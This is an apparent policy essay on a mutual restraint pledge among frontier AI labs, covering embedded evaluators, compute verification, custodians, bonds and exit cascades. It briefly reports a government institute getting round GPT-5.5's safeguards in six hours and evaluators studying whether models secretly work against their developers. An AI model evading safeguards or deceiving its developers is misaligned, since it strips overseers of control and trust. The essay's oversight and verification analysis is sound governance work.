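> 6. The wait ends after 60 days if the Evaluator confirms that the signer can reliably monitor the model. Otherwise it continues until the Evaluator does so.
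> 7. The Custodian must decide any dispute within ten days. The restrictions continue until it decides.

The duty now begins when a lab wants to use a model, so it no longer matters when training officially ends. The exemption has a size limit because computing power is easier to measure than a researcher's purpose, which is easy to misstate. For a similar reason, Alaga and Schuett suggest restricting the data and computing power for safety research during a pause. Paragraph 6 uses OpenAI's first test and keeps the burden of proof on the signer, so the signer would have to keep waiting if the result were inconclusive.

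All this depends on an evaluator who can see which models the staff are using. thezvi doubts that anyone could specify a written risk report that a determined lab couldn't easily game, and sees embedded evaluators as only a partial answer. The evaluator would also need firm instructions about what counts as reliable monitoring. Otherwise, a 60-day wait could become an indefinite ban under paragraph 6.

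Even a lab that fully complied with the amended clause might lose little time. If it would have spent 45 days on security checks before using a new model anyway, a 60-day wait would delay it by only 15 days. It could also keep using its previous model throughout. Drafters who wanted a full year's delay would need to make the wait much longer or add a cap on the computing power that signers use for AI research.

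## How could each signer know that the others are keeping it?

A lab that secretly broke the pledge would gain at the other signers' expense, so the others would want to find out quickly. They could more easily check a promise about public acts than one about what happens on a company's own computers.

| Obligation | What someone must be able to see | Means | Available in late 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|
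| Delay before release | When training ended and when customers got the model | Public record, embedded evaluator | Mostly |
| Waiting period | Which models researchers use, and for what | Records of model use, staff interviews | Partly, where evaluators have broad access |
| Capability limit | Scores of the newest internal models | Outside tests before internal use | Partly, for selected models |
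| Compute cap | How many chips the lab controls and what they run | Chip counts, electricity use, training logs | Chip counts yes, proof of use no |
| Full pause | That no large training run exists anywhere, even on rented chips | All of these, and whistleblowers | No |

Tests also have to cover the version of a model that the lab uses. Before OpenAI released GPT-5.5, the UK's AI Security Institute found a way round its safeguards in six hours. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem, but the institute could not properly test the final configuration, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026).

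### Counting chips and checking logs

Suppose a lab has 100,000 chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ operations a second, and uses 40 percent of that capacity. In 60 days the chips perform about 2 × 10²⁶ operations. An auditor can compare this total with the computing power that the lab declares for each project. If the accounts are accurate to within 5 percent, a hidden project could still use 10²⁵ operations. That is far too little to train a rival to the lab's main model, but it would be enough for many experiments with new methods.

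The total also doesn't show what the chips were doing. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes a way to check this. During training, the chips regularly record a fingerprint, a short code that identifies the model's weights (the numbers it learns) without revealing them. The lab keeps its data, settings and saved copies of the model. Later, an inspector picks a few stretches of the training at random, reruns them from the saved copies and checks that the fingerprints match. A lab that had trained something else would need to forge a record that passed this test. The method requires chips whose records the inspector can trust.

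In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker and colleagues (2025) identify six largely independent ways to check compliance. Three use security features in chips or devices attached to them, and three rely on people, such as whistleblowers. Baker and colleagues warn that many of the technologies have yet to be built or stress-tested.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) gives similar reasons for caution about audits. It defines four levels of assurance. At the lowest, which matches the best current practice, auditors still rely heavily on what the company tells them. They could rule out serious deception by the company only at the highest level, and the top two levels are not yet feasible. This is a bigger problem for a pledge than for an ordinary safety audit, because a lab that defects is by definition deceiving its rivals.

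Whistleblowers can help because a large training run is hard to keep secret from the staff who work on it. If 100 people know about a forbidden project and each independently has a 1 percent chance of reporting it, there is a 63 percent chance that somebody will. Each person's chance of reporting depends on how safe they feel. OpenAI recently fired three safety researchers, ostensibly for sharing information inappropriately during an outside collaboration on safety. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi thinks the firings could discourage others from speaking, whether or not they were justified. A pledge should therefore let employees contact the custodian without breaking their confidentiality agreements, and count retaliation against them as a breach.

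### Six evaluators at Anthropic

Of these means, only embedded evaluators have advanced much since September, when Anthropic and OpenAI promised them "employee-like" access. Before then, outside testers worked largely on the labs' terms. When METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, for example, the company's communications and legal team had to approve the published summary (METR, 2026).

The labs eventually gave up that control, but as late as 5 October both were still seeking strict editorial control over what evaluators could publish, according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI said that it was not seeking to approve the full text of reports.

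On 15 October Anthropic announced that it had brought in six METR employees. They have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) adds that Anthropic staff may share information with them as they would with a colleague who works on alignment risk.

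Customer data, legally privileged information and the architecture of Anthropic's models remain off limits. According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, the company worries about leaks of the architecture because the evaluators may also work for its competitors, but it says it will generally try to share architectural details when a question requires them. METR may publish its findings on risks, incidents and Anthropic's practices. Anthropic cannot veto the findings, but it can require redactions in narrow categories set in advance, and METR may then say publicly whether it thinks the redactions were justified.

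Anthropic gives evaluators three tiers of access, and only METR has the highest. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is in the lowest tier, where evaluators investigate narrow questions and need Anthropic's approval to publish.

METR's terms would be mostly enough to check a waiting period. People who can use internal tools and question staff can find out which model a research team is using without seeing the model's architecture. A compute cap would be harder to check, because the architecture helps an auditor estimate how much computing power a training run should have needed.

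### Four assessors at OpenAI

OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November.

| Assessor | What it examines | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developer, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months |
| METR | Misbehavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far | Narrower than METR had proposed |
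| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks, and no public results on internal-only models |
| Goodfire | The inner workings of models during training | Reports mainly to OpenAI's own researchers |

Apollo's terms give its assessors far less access than an employee has. OpenAI selects the staff they may talk to, although Apollo can suggest candidates, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. If anyone else approaches the assessors, the assessors must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, as Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports. Apollo can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so. The assessors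 can't read OpenAI's internal Slack messages.

OpenAI answered that embedded evaluation has no agreed standards yet, that it expects to deepen these relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list. Tomek Korbak, one of the three fired researchers, called Altman's promise "an awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to walk back quietly. thezvi considers the four projects worthwhile but notes that OpenAI presented them as fulfilling the White House Accord, without mentioning Altman's pledge. In a later post, thezvi attributed some of the shortfall at both labs to intellectual property, which even a well-meaning company has to protect.

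The most important gap for a mutual pledge is that none of the four organisations has the job of checking whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. They might discover that a model had tried to deceive its developer and still not know whether the developer had observed a waiting period.

The evaluators need continuous access because, if they have to request each record, they can request only the ones they suspect exist. The investigation of the Hugging Face attack shows the problem. METR and Redwood Research, another nonprofit, had planned to spend two days at OpenAI. Reuters reports that they needed six days over three visits and received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after they had pointed out gaps.

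Even at Anthropic, the evaluators can read only a fraction of what the company produces. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs says that six people cannot audit a frontier lab and will spend most of their capacity keeping up with documents. That is a fair objection to a general audit, but checking a single rule takes less work. Suppose a lab runs 1,000 research projects and uses a forbidden model in 20 of them. If evaluators inspect 50 projects at random each month, they have a 64 percent chance of finding at least one violation in the first month and an 87 percent chance within two months. This works only if the evaluators choose the sample and the list of projects is complete, so they would also have to look for projects the lab had left out.

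### What the custodian does

Even if every lab had good evaluators, rivals could not read the evaluators' reports, which would be full of trade secrets. The evaluators therefore send their findings to the custodian, which tells the signers only whether each lab has complied. Similarly, if the activation quorum is a share of computing power, each lab could send its own figure to the custodian, which would announce only whether the signers had reached the required share.

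METR has already pooled information from several companies for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. The companies could redact or anonymise non-public information about themselves, and METR sent them a draft a week before publication to notify them, not to ask for their approval. But any company could withdraw partway through for any reason. Under a pledge, a lab that had broken its promise would use that right just before the evaluators found out, so the duty to supply information must last as long as the pledge does.

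Labs will also worry that evaluators may carry secrets to their rivals. Reuters reported that measures under discussion in October included having lab employees watch the evaluators and barring anyone embedded at one lab from working at another at the same time. Observers would probably make staff less candid. Separate teams for each lab are a better solution, and they work well with a custodian who receives only their conclusions. METR's team at Anthropic already works apart from METR's other researchers, who cannot see its work.

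The custodian would be an attractive target for thieves. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen a key that gave access to public models and later probed its systems, though it believes they obtained nothing sensitive. The custodian should therefore keep only the conclusions and the fingerprints of training records, and leave the records at the labs.

The custodian's hardest job is to declare a breach. Evaluators depend on good relations with the people they work beside, so they should establish the facts and leave the ruling to the custodian. When an evaluator reports a suspected breach, the custodian would ask the lab to respond, send a second team to repeat the check, and rule within the ten days that the sample clause allows. It would publish the ruling without the confidential evidence.

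### Who should choose and pay the watchers?

Labs currently choose their own evaluators. A mutual pledge would allow a better arrangement, in which the other signers could choose each lab's evaluator. The other signers would have good reason to pick somebody strict, because they lose if the lab cheats. The lab could object to a candidate with ties to a competitor.

Brundage and colleagues recommend protections that would suit both evaluators and the custodian. Auditors should disclose their financial relationships and work on standard terms, so that companies can't shop for a lenient one. People who move between labs and auditors should first observe a cooling-off period. The paper also calls for payment arrangements that make auditors less dependent on the companies they audit. Signers could do this by paying several years in advance into a fund that the custodian can draw on regardless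 of what it finds.

Deciding who can remove the custodian is harder. If any one signer could dismiss it, an accused lab would do so. Requiring a simple majority would still let three cheating labs out of the five dismiss it. One solution is to appoint the custodian for a single fixed term, so that it doesn't need to seek reappointment. Dismissing it earlier would require the agreement of four of the five signers and would never be allowed while a case is open.

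The conflict of interest involves access as well as money. METR does not charge labs for its risk assessments, although they give it access to models and free use of them, according to METR's *Featured Research*. It also raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026, which makes it less dependent on any lab, but it still needs labs to give it access. METR and Redwood acknowledged that the risk of deterring developers from inviting outside evaluators influenced how they drafted and redacted their Hugging Face report, though they stood by its findings.

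Other ties are more awkward. OpenAI reportedly considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion before hiring it as an assessor, and thezvi thinks the new arrangement looks much like contract work. *Frontier AI Auditing* argues for a much larger auditing industry, and its co-authors include staff of METR, Apollo and Transluce, all of which would benefit from that growth.

The harshest accusation comes from Hot Air, a conservative site, which claims that the outside auditors are only formally separate from Anthropic because they share funders and friends in the effective altruism movement. Its case relies heavily on gossip about people's private lives, and it doesn't show that anyone has softened a finding. Anthropic requires its evaluators to hold no shares in the company and not to depend on it financially, but that rule doesn't cover friendships or shared donors. The accusation would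 be much weaker if OpenAI, Meta and the other signers chose Anthropic's evaluators.

### How often would an honest lab be accused?

Suppose evaluators check each of the five labs every month, and each check has a 2 percent chance of wrongly finding a breach. That makes 60 checks a year. If the errors are independent and every lab is honest, the chance of at least one false accusation in the year is

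1 − 0.98⁶⁰ ≈ 0.70.

If checks wrongly accuse honest labs 2 percent of the time, most accusations will be false unless cheating is common. Suppose labs cheat in 1 percent of months and a check catches cheating 80 percent of the time. In 10,000 monthly checks, evaluators would catch 80 of the 100 cases of cheating and wrongly accuse honest labs 198 times. The table shows how much it helps to have a second team repeat any check that finds a breach.

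| | One check | Breach confirmed by a second check |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a false accusation within a year | 70% | 2.4% |
| Chance of catching a cheat in any one month | 80% | 64% |
| Share of accusations that are true | 29% | 94% |

The second team misses some real breaches, but a lab that cheated every month would have less than a 5 percent chance of going undetected for three months. The improvement depends on the two teams making different mistakes. If the first team's error came from vague wording in the pledge, the second team would probably repeat it.

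### Why punishments should be short

Economists studying price-fixing cartels have also faced the problem of false alarms. *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information* (Green and Porter, 1984) models firms that agree to limit production to keep prices high. Each firm sees the market price but not the others' output, so a low price may mean that another firm has cheated or only that demand has fallen.

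The firms keep the agreement going with a trigger price. If the price falls below it, they all return to ordinary competition for a fixed period and then cooperate again. In equilibrium nobody cheats, so every price war follows a fall in demand. The firms know this but have to go through with the price war anyway, because if they excused low prices, each of them could cheat safely.

The five-lab game can be used to estimate how long a suspension must last to deter cheating, assuming that its payoffs are monthly, that there is a single check, and that any accusation suspends the pledge for everyone. An accusation then arises in 9.6 percent of months if all five labs are honest, and in 82 percent if one cheats. Cheating brings a lab an extra 2 at once but makes a suspension 72 percentage points more likely. A one-month suspension lowers the cheating lab's payoff by at most 2, or an expected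 1.4, which is too little to deter it. A two-month suspension lowers the payoff by about 3.4, or an expected 2.4, which is more than the lab gains by cheating.

With two-month suspensions, honest labs would restrain themselves 84 percent of the time. If the first accusation ended the pledge permanently, the pledge would last about ten months on average. This harsher rule would also deter cheating, but a false accusation would eventually end a pledge that everyone was keeping. Second checks would help far more than harsher punishment. With them, honest labs would face a suspension about once in 40 years, and two months would still be long enough to deter cheating.

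The comparison with cartels is imperfect. Firms can return to the old price after a price war, but labs that raced for two months would keep the models they had built, and an accident during those months might be irreversible. An evaluator, however, can identify which lab cheated, which firms in a cartel can't do from the market price. The custodian could therefore penalise the accused lab without ending the others' restraint.

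### Should rivals see each other's progress?

More information can make a race more dangerous. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016) models teams that differ in capability and each choose how much care to take. Taking care slows a team down, so a team can improve its chance of winning by taking less. The winner's level of care determines the risk of disaster. In this model, the danger increases as teams know more about their own and each other's capabilities.

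For example, suppose there are only two teams, and losing to the other is as bad for each team as a disaster. Suppose also that each team's capability is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 2, on a scale where dropping all precautions is worth 1.

| What each team knows | Risk of disaster |
|---|---|
| Neither team's capability | 0% |
| Its own capability | 33% |
| Both teams' capabilities | 42% |

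When both teams' capabilities are known, a leader who is 0.2 ahead can take only 0.2 units of care without losing the race, which leaves an 80 percent risk. With a lead of 1 or more, it can take every precaution and still win. Knowing the capabilities is therefore dangerous mainly when the race is close and losing would be very bad for the teams. If teams didn't mind losing, they would take full care whatever they knew.

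In Fudenberg and Koh's model, by contrast, visibility helps firms pace themselves because they can respond to each other over time. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, each team chooses its level of care only once, so nobody can retaliate later.

A pledge in force fixes some precautions, so labs are less free to weaken them for speed. But a lab that learned its rival was a few weeks from overtaking it would have a strong reason to cheat, or to cut any precautions the pledge left optional. OpenAI's decision to publish its perplexity scores could give labs such a reason if close competitors did the same. The custodian should therefore tell signers whether their rivals have complied, but not how capable the rivals' unreleased models are.

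## What would make breaking the pledge cost more than keeping it?

Catching a lab that breaks the pledge achieves little if the lab loses nothing as a result. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) defines a commitment as binding oneself so that going back on it is impossible or brings a loss. Gan (2026) points out in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* that the White House Accord sets no penalties and doesn't address speed, so it falls short of that definition.

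A bond can add a cost to breaking the pledge. Each signer deposits money or another asset with the custodian and loses the deposit if the custodian finds that the signer broke the pledge.

### The bond rule

A lab that is thinking of cheating will compare what it would gain with what it could expect to lose. Call the gain *g*, the chance of detection *p* and the bond *B*. Cheating doesn't pay when

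*p* × *B* > *g*.

In the five-lab game, a lab that races while the other four restrain themselves gets 4 instead of 2, so its gain, *g*, is 2. With a 50 percent chance of detection, the bond must be at least 4. At exactly 4, a lab that cheats breaks even on average.

| Chance of detection | 100% | 80% | 50% | 20% | 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest bond | 2 | 2.5 | 4 | 10 | 20 |

The same rule applies to a lab that cheats every month until the evaluators catch it. If they have a 50 percent chance of catching it each month, the lab can expect to cheat for two months and gain 4 before it loses the bond.

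Honest labs will sometimes lose their bonds by mistake. If *q* is the chance of a wrongful finding, cheating raises the risk of losing the bond by only *p* − *q*, so the rule becomes (*p* − *q*) × *B* > *g*. Suppose, as before, that a monthly check catches 80 percent of cheats and wrongly accuses 2 percent of honest labs. The bond must then exceed 2.56, and an honest lab would lose about 0.05 a month on average through error. If a second team must confirm each finding, the rates fall to 64 percent and 0.04 percent. The minimum bond rises to 3.13, but the honest lab's average loss falls to about 0.001 a month. A lab that means to keep its word should therefore prefer the larger bond with the second check.

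### Deposits in theory and in the laboratory

*Providing Public Goods Without Strong Sanctioning Institutions* (Gerber and Wichardt, 2007) shows how a deposit can be added to a conditional promise. Each player first decides whether to pay a deposit into a neutral fund. If anyone refuses, the fund returns all the money and everyone plays the ordinary game. If everyone pays, each player gets its deposit back only by contributing its agreed share. Contributing is then the best choice whatever the others do, if the deposit exceeds the net saving from not contributing. In the five-lab game that saving is 3 − 1 = 2, which is also the smallest bond when detection is certain.

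The fund already has the money, so it never has to collect a fine. It only has to refuse demands to return the money, and Gerber and Wichardt suggest that the players could bear the burden of proving that they contributed.

But a deposit doesn't get labs to start signing. If the fund keeps even a small fee when an attempt fails, there are two stable outcomes, one where everybody pays and one where nobody does.

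*Enforcing Compliance with Environmental Agreements in the Absence of Strong Institutions* (Cherry and McEvoy, 2013) tested deposits in the laboratory. Participants decided whether to join an agreement and pay a deposit. If enough of them joined, the members chose their contributions, and those who kept their word got the deposit back. If too few joined, everyone got a refund and played an ordinary contribution game. When the agreement required everyone to join, groups came close to the best result they could have achieved together. When it required only some of them, deposits were far less effective and sometimes disruptive. This is another reason to prefer a high quorum.

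An earlier experiment shows how enforcement can backfire. McEvoy (2008) let coalition members break their commitments and made them pay for enforcement. Total contributions fell, partly because many members cheated and partly because a coalition needed more members to be worth joining. Requiring everyone to join raised contributions significantly.

Deposits may also help when they are too small to deter anyone. Cherry and McEvoy (2017), in *Refundable Deposits as Enforcement Mechanisms in Cooperative Agreements*, found that such deposits helped groups to coordinate, and that the agreements remained highly effective when participants were unsure how much they stood to gain. This may be because people who pay a deposit show the others that they expect the agreement to work.

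### How large would a real bond be?

Anthropic's prospectus for its November listing allows a rough estimate. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus* (2026) puts its 2025 revenue at $4.59 billion. Annual accounts in an American prospectus must be audited, but this figure is already out of date. Kahawatungu's *Anthropic S-1 IPO Filing* (2026) gives revenue of $11.56 billion and operating income of $974 million for the second quarter of 2026 alone, though quarterly figures are usually unaudited.

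Suppose cheating gives the company a three-month lead, the lead raises its revenue by 25 percent, and half of the extra revenue is profit. All three are guesses. The table shows the resulting bond if the gain lasts three months or two years, and a third estimate based on the value of the whole company.

| What the three-month lead brings | Gain | Bond at 50% detection |
|---|---|---|
| Extra profit for three months | $1.4 billion | $2.9 billion |
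| Extra profit for two years, because customers stay | $11.6 billion | $23 billion |
| 8.25% of a company worth $1.5 trillion | $124 billion | $248 billion |

The 8.25 percent comes from Gan's model, in which three labs compete for a commercial prize that makes up half of the industry's value. Arriving a month earlier raises a lab's expected payoff by 2.75 percent. Of this, 2.5 points come from better odds of winning the prize, and the rest from being paid sooner. The $1.5 trillion is what some investors thought Anthropic was worth when it published the prospectus, according to *Anthropic opens books on AI's explosive growth and staggering costs* (Saini and Wang, 2026). Gan's numbers are illustrative and leave out the extra risk of catastrophe that the cheating lab would share, which would reduce its gain. The estimates based on revenue are probably too low, because they assume no growth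 at a company whose half-year revenue had risen fourteenfold in a year.

The right size for the bond depends mostly on what the labs think they are competing for. A few billion dollars would be enough if it is next quarter's customers, but if it is lasting control of the market, the bond would have to be about three times the $81.3 billion that, according to UA.News, Anthropic raised in the largest listing in history.

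Frequent checks can greatly reduce the highest figure. If the signers work at half speed and one secretly works at full speed, that lab needs six months to build a three-month lead. With a 64 percent chance of detection each month, it has about a 0.2 percent chance of getting that far undetected. On average, it would cheat for 1.6 months before being caught and gain a lead of about 0.8 months, worth $32 billion by Gan's numbers. A bond slightly larger than that, roughly 2 percent of the company's value, would be enough, provided the lab stopped racing once the custodian had ruled against it.

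### Paying in instalments

A fixed end date also weakens a pledge. In the last month, a lab has no future cooperation to lose, so it races. Every lab expects this, so none has a reason to hold back the month before either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier month.

Salizzoni, Mergoni Cecchelli and colleagues (2026), in *Refundable Deposits*, use deposits to stop this unravelling. In each period, the players see what everyone did and then decide whether to add to their stakes. A neutral intermediary returns the stakes at the end unless someone has deviated, so players still have something to lose when no future rounds remain. Salizzoni and colleagues prove that each player will choose to pay at every stage, and that in a prisoner's dilemma two or three rounds can be enough to sustain cooperation.

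They also point out that a single payment at the start is the most expensive way to post a bond, because it ties up the money for longest. If holding money in escrow costs a lab 6 percent a year after interest, a $32 billion bond paid at the start of a one-year pledge would cost it about $1.9 billion, while twelve equal monthly payments would cost about $1 billion. The bond would be small in the early months, but a lab has the most future cooperation to lose then. However, the proof assumes that players see one another's actions perfectly, and labs would have to rely on what the custodian told them.

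### What can a lab put up?

| Collateral | Main attraction | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Cash in escrow | Its value is certain | It ties up money the lab wants for chips |
| Letter of credit | The lab keeps its cash, and a bank pays on the custodian's demand | The bank charges a fee and may want security of its own |
| Shares | They gain value if the lab pulls ahead | They are hard to value before a listing |
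| Computing capacity | Losing it slows the cheat down | Chips age quickly, and suppliers may have to consent |
| Licences to rivals | They remove the lead itself | They spread the capability that the pledge was meant to delay |

The economist Oliver Williamson compared collateral of this sort to an exchange of hostages. In *Credible Commitments* (1983), he argued that firms can support a bargain by giving each other something they would hate to lose. But whoever holds a hostage may want to keep it, so he wrote that a king who loves two daughters equally should send the ugly one, because her captor is less likely to be tempted. The best collateral for a pledge is therefore worth a lot to the lab that posts it and little to anyone who helps decide whether the lab loses it.

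Williamson's cases included Canadian oil companies that competed with one another but also supplied one another's fuel. Each depended on its rivals in some places, so each had a reason to treat them fairly. Some AI labs are in a similar position. Anthropic has contracts worth roughly $637 billion for computing power, according to Kahawatungu, and its suppliers include Google and SpaceXAI. Google could hurt Anthropic by cutting off its supply of chips, but it would lose a very large customer. OpenAI and Meta are not among the suppliers, so this mutual dependence covers only some of the labs.

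Computing capacity can also be held as a deposit indefinitely, because its owner can keep using it remotely. Patell and Guest describe this advantage in *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026), a study of how the United States could reassure other countries that it would not use powerful AI against them. If a deposit has a fixed return date, its owner can wait for that date and then break the promise. They suggest instead placing chips somewhere that the owner can use but doesn't control, so that the host can seize or destroy them after a breach. A lab could likewise keep some of its chips in a data centre that the custodian controls. *The Comprehension-Gated Agent Economy* (2026) proposes a smaller version for AI agents, which would deposit computing time and forfeit it if they violated a contract.

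Shares suit a bond of about 2 percent of a company's value, because the bond then grows with the company. Using shares need not change who controls the lab. According to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic IPO Filing Shows Customers Paying Over $1M A Year Has Nearly Doubled Since April* (2026), Anthropic already has non-voting shares, and its founders hold 50.1 percent of the votes through a single special share. For Google and Meta, 2 percent of the parent company's value would be the wrong measure, because most of that value lies outside the lab.

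The most unusual form of collateral is a licence. The lab agrees that if it breaks the pledge, the other signers may use whatever it developed in breach. In Gan's model, labs that publish all their capability findings immediately slow down to the pace that suits them jointly, because nobody can get ahead. A forfeited licence would have a similar effect after the breach, and the penalty would match the size of the lead. But the penalty would come late, and it would give four more labs a capability they had agreed to delay, so they would have to observe the waiting period before using it.

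### Who should receive a forfeited bond?

The other signers have the best claim to a forfeited bond. In the five-lab game, each of them gets 1 instead of 2 in a month when one lab cheats, so a bond of 4 would exactly cover their losses. But a successful false accusation would also bring each of them 1. With the $32 billion bond, each would receive $8 billion. This incentive to accuse falsely would be especially dangerous if the other signers also chose the accused lab's evaluators.

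The custodian decides the case, so it should not keep the money. It also cannot simply cancel forfeited shares, because their value would pass back to the lab's remaining shareholders.

That leaves an outside recipient, such as a disaster relief fund, which the signers name in advance. It should be something the labs don't care about too much. If a lab values each dollar given to the fund at 30 cents, it loses only 70 cents per dollar forfeited, so a bond of 4 has to rise to 5.7 to have the same deterrent effect. AI safety organisations would be a poor choice because some of them supply the evaluators. A rival that knowingly made a false accusation could also forfeit part of its own bond, though the pledge would need to exempt whistleblowers.

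### Would a court uphold the forfeiture?

A contract normally requires consideration, meaning each side gives something in return for what it gets. Labs that exchanged promises of restraint would meet this requirement, but Anthropic's and OpenAI's unilateral pledges to admit evaluators would not, so a rival would struggle to sue over them. The wording must also commit the lab to something. Lawyers would call Anthropic's June forecast an illusory promise, because it leaves the choice with the company.

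American courts will generally enforce liquidated damages, a sum agreed in advance and payable on a breach, if the sum is reasonable given the expected or actual loss and the difficulty of proving it. They treat an unreasonably large sum as a penalty and won't enforce it. This can conflict with the bond rule, which depends on the cheat's gain and the chance of detection instead of the victims' loss. In the five-lab game, the other labs lose a total of 4 from one month of cheating. With a 50 percent chance of detection, a bond of 4 deters cheating and matches the loss. With a 20 percent chance, deterrence requires a bond of 10, and a court might well refuse to enforce a sum two and a half times the loss. Sending the money to a charity would make it even harder to defend as compensation.

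English law is more permissive. In *Cavendish v Makdessi* (2015), the UK Supreme Court asked whether the consequence of a breach was out of all proportion to the innocent party's legitimate interest in having the promise kept. In a companion case, the court upheld an £85 charge for overstaying in a car park, even though the operator had suffered no direct loss. Labs could argue that their interest in preventing a race goes far beyond lost sales. English law therefore looks safer for a large bond, provided the court doesn't strike down the whole pledge as a restraint of trade.

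A deposit makes collection easier in either country. McEvoy (2013), in *Enforcing compliance with international environmental agreements using a deposit-refund system*, argues that enforcement must be strong enough to deter and credible enough that people expect it to happen. When the custodian already holds the money, the lab has to sue to recover it. The lab could still win if the court decided the forfeiture was a penalty.

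The signers could send appeals against the custodian's rulings to arbitration, as clothing brands did with disputes under the Bangladesh Accord. Arbitrators can sit in private, which protects trade secrets, and the parties can choose arbitrators who understand the technology. Courts in more than 170 countries recognise arbitrators' awards under a 1958 convention.

Money may be a poor remedy if a lab is about to use a dangerous model, so the other signers would want an injunction, a court order not to use it. Courts are more willing to forbid an act than to compel one. In 1852, an English judge barred the soprano Johanna Wagner from singing at a rival theatre, although he could not make her sing at the one that had hired her. Enforcing a duty not to use a model in AI research would likewise only require a court to forbid an act. A lab that ignored the order would risk rising fines, and its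 executives could go to prison.

Directors also have to justify posting the bond. Courts in Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated, rarely overturn a decision that directors made in good faith, with proper information and no conflict of interest. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its board must weigh the public benefit as well as shareholders' financial interests. The board of an ordinary corporation would have to show that the pledge served its shareholders, perhaps by reducing a danger to the business. Risking 2 percent of the company on a promise that the board intends to keep seems defensible, but risking half would be much harder to justify.

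### Labs that could pay any bond, and labs that could pay none

A lab that expects a decisive lead may be willing to forfeit its bond. Even if the lab staked its entire value, a 50 percent chance of detection would deter it only from gains smaller than half that value. Patell and Guest raise the same problem for states, since powerful AI might create so much wealth that a sum which looks enormous today would be trivial to whoever controlled the AI. They suggest raising the deposit as the economy grows or, more speculatively, depositing things that AI can't make more abundant, such as prized historical artefacts.

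Bonds in shares or licences suit labs better, because their value rises with the prize. They still fail if the winner becomes powerful enough to ignore the custodian and the courts, so enforcement has the best chance of working before then. A lab has to cheat for some time before its lead becomes decisive, and during that time the bond is still large compared with what the lab has gained. Monthly checks, injunctions and the loss of chips all work best in that period, but they would not help much if a lab could reach a decisive lead between checks.

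Small labs have the opposite problem. Gerber and Wichardt show that a player must have enough resources for both the deposit and the contribution. In the five-lab game, these are 2 and 3, so a lab needs at least 5. They propose working in stages. A lab with only 2.5 could take on half the restraint with half the deposit, get the deposit back after an inspection, and use it for the next stage.

Making each bond proportional to the lab's value may deter a small lab too little, though it also sounds fair. Suppose a lab worth $50 billion posts a bond of 2 percent of its value, or $1 billion. If cheating would give it a 10 percent chance of reaching the front and doubling its value, its expected gain is $5 billion. With a 64 percent chance of detection, the bond would have to be nearly $8 billion, or 16 percent of the lab's value, to offset that gain. The drafters might accept a smaller bond from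 such a lab if it ran its large training jobs on chips that the custodian could switch off.

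## What happens when one signer leaves?

A bond deters a lab from cheating, but a lab can also leave the pledge openly. It may leave because it wants to race, or because it has a new owner, a hostile government or a competitor outside the pledge that is catching up. The remaining signers must then decide whether the pledge is still worth keeping. If another one leaves, the rest must decide again.

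### How an exit cascade works

The sociologist Mark Granovetter built the standard model of such chains in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978). He defined a person's threshold as the number or share of others who must make a choice before that person makes it too. At that point, the benefits of the choice begin to exceed its costs for that person. From everyone's thresholds, he could calculate how many people would end up making each choice.

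For a pledge, it is easier to count the members who remain. Suppose lab A will stay only if the group has five members, B only if it has at least four, C at least three and D at least two. Lab E then leaves because its new owner dislikes the pledge.

| Latest exit | Labs still in | Who leaves next |
|---|---|---|
| E | A, B, C, D | A, which needs five |
| A | B, C, D | B, which needs four |
| B | C, D | C, which needs three |
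| C | D | D, which needs two |

Now suppose that B needs only three members. E and A still leave, but B, C and D stay, because three members are enough for each of them. If A had been willing to stay in a group of four, nobody would have followed E. If instead only D changed, and was willing to stay even alone, A, B and C would still leave. How far a cascade runs therefore depends on the least committed signers.

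If a pledge binds its signers only while all five belong, one exit automatically releases the other four, including any that wanted to continue. The drafters should therefore set the number of signers needed to keep the pledge in force separately from the number needed to activate it.

However, a lower number lets a lab gain by leaving. In the five-lab game, a signer's payoff rises from 2 to 4 if it leaves and the other four stay, but falls to 0 if they all leave too. A lab therefore has a good reason to stay if it knows its exit would destroy the pledge. That threat can't prevent an exit that a lab can't avoid, such as one its government demands.

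### The Net-Zero Banking Alliance

Banks recently went through something close to a full cascade. The Net-Zero Banking Alliance began in 2021 under the United Nations Environment Programme's finance initiative, and its members promised to align their lending and investment with net-zero carbon emissions by 2050. It had nearly 150 members at its peak, according to AFP's *UN-backed climate banking alliance ceases operations* (2025).

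The Net Zero Banking Alliance's least committed members had influenced its rules from early on. In 2022, several large American banks, including JPMorgan and Bank of America, reportedly threatened to leave over stricter enforcement of the targets. The alliance then said it would impose no additional requirements, according to GTR's *Six big US banks pull out of Net Zero Banking Alliance*.

The exits began a month after Donald Trump won the 2024 election. ClimaTalk's *Dropouts* gives the dates of most of the early ones.

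| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 6 December 2024 | Goldman Sachs leaves |
| About two weeks later | Wells Fargo leaves |
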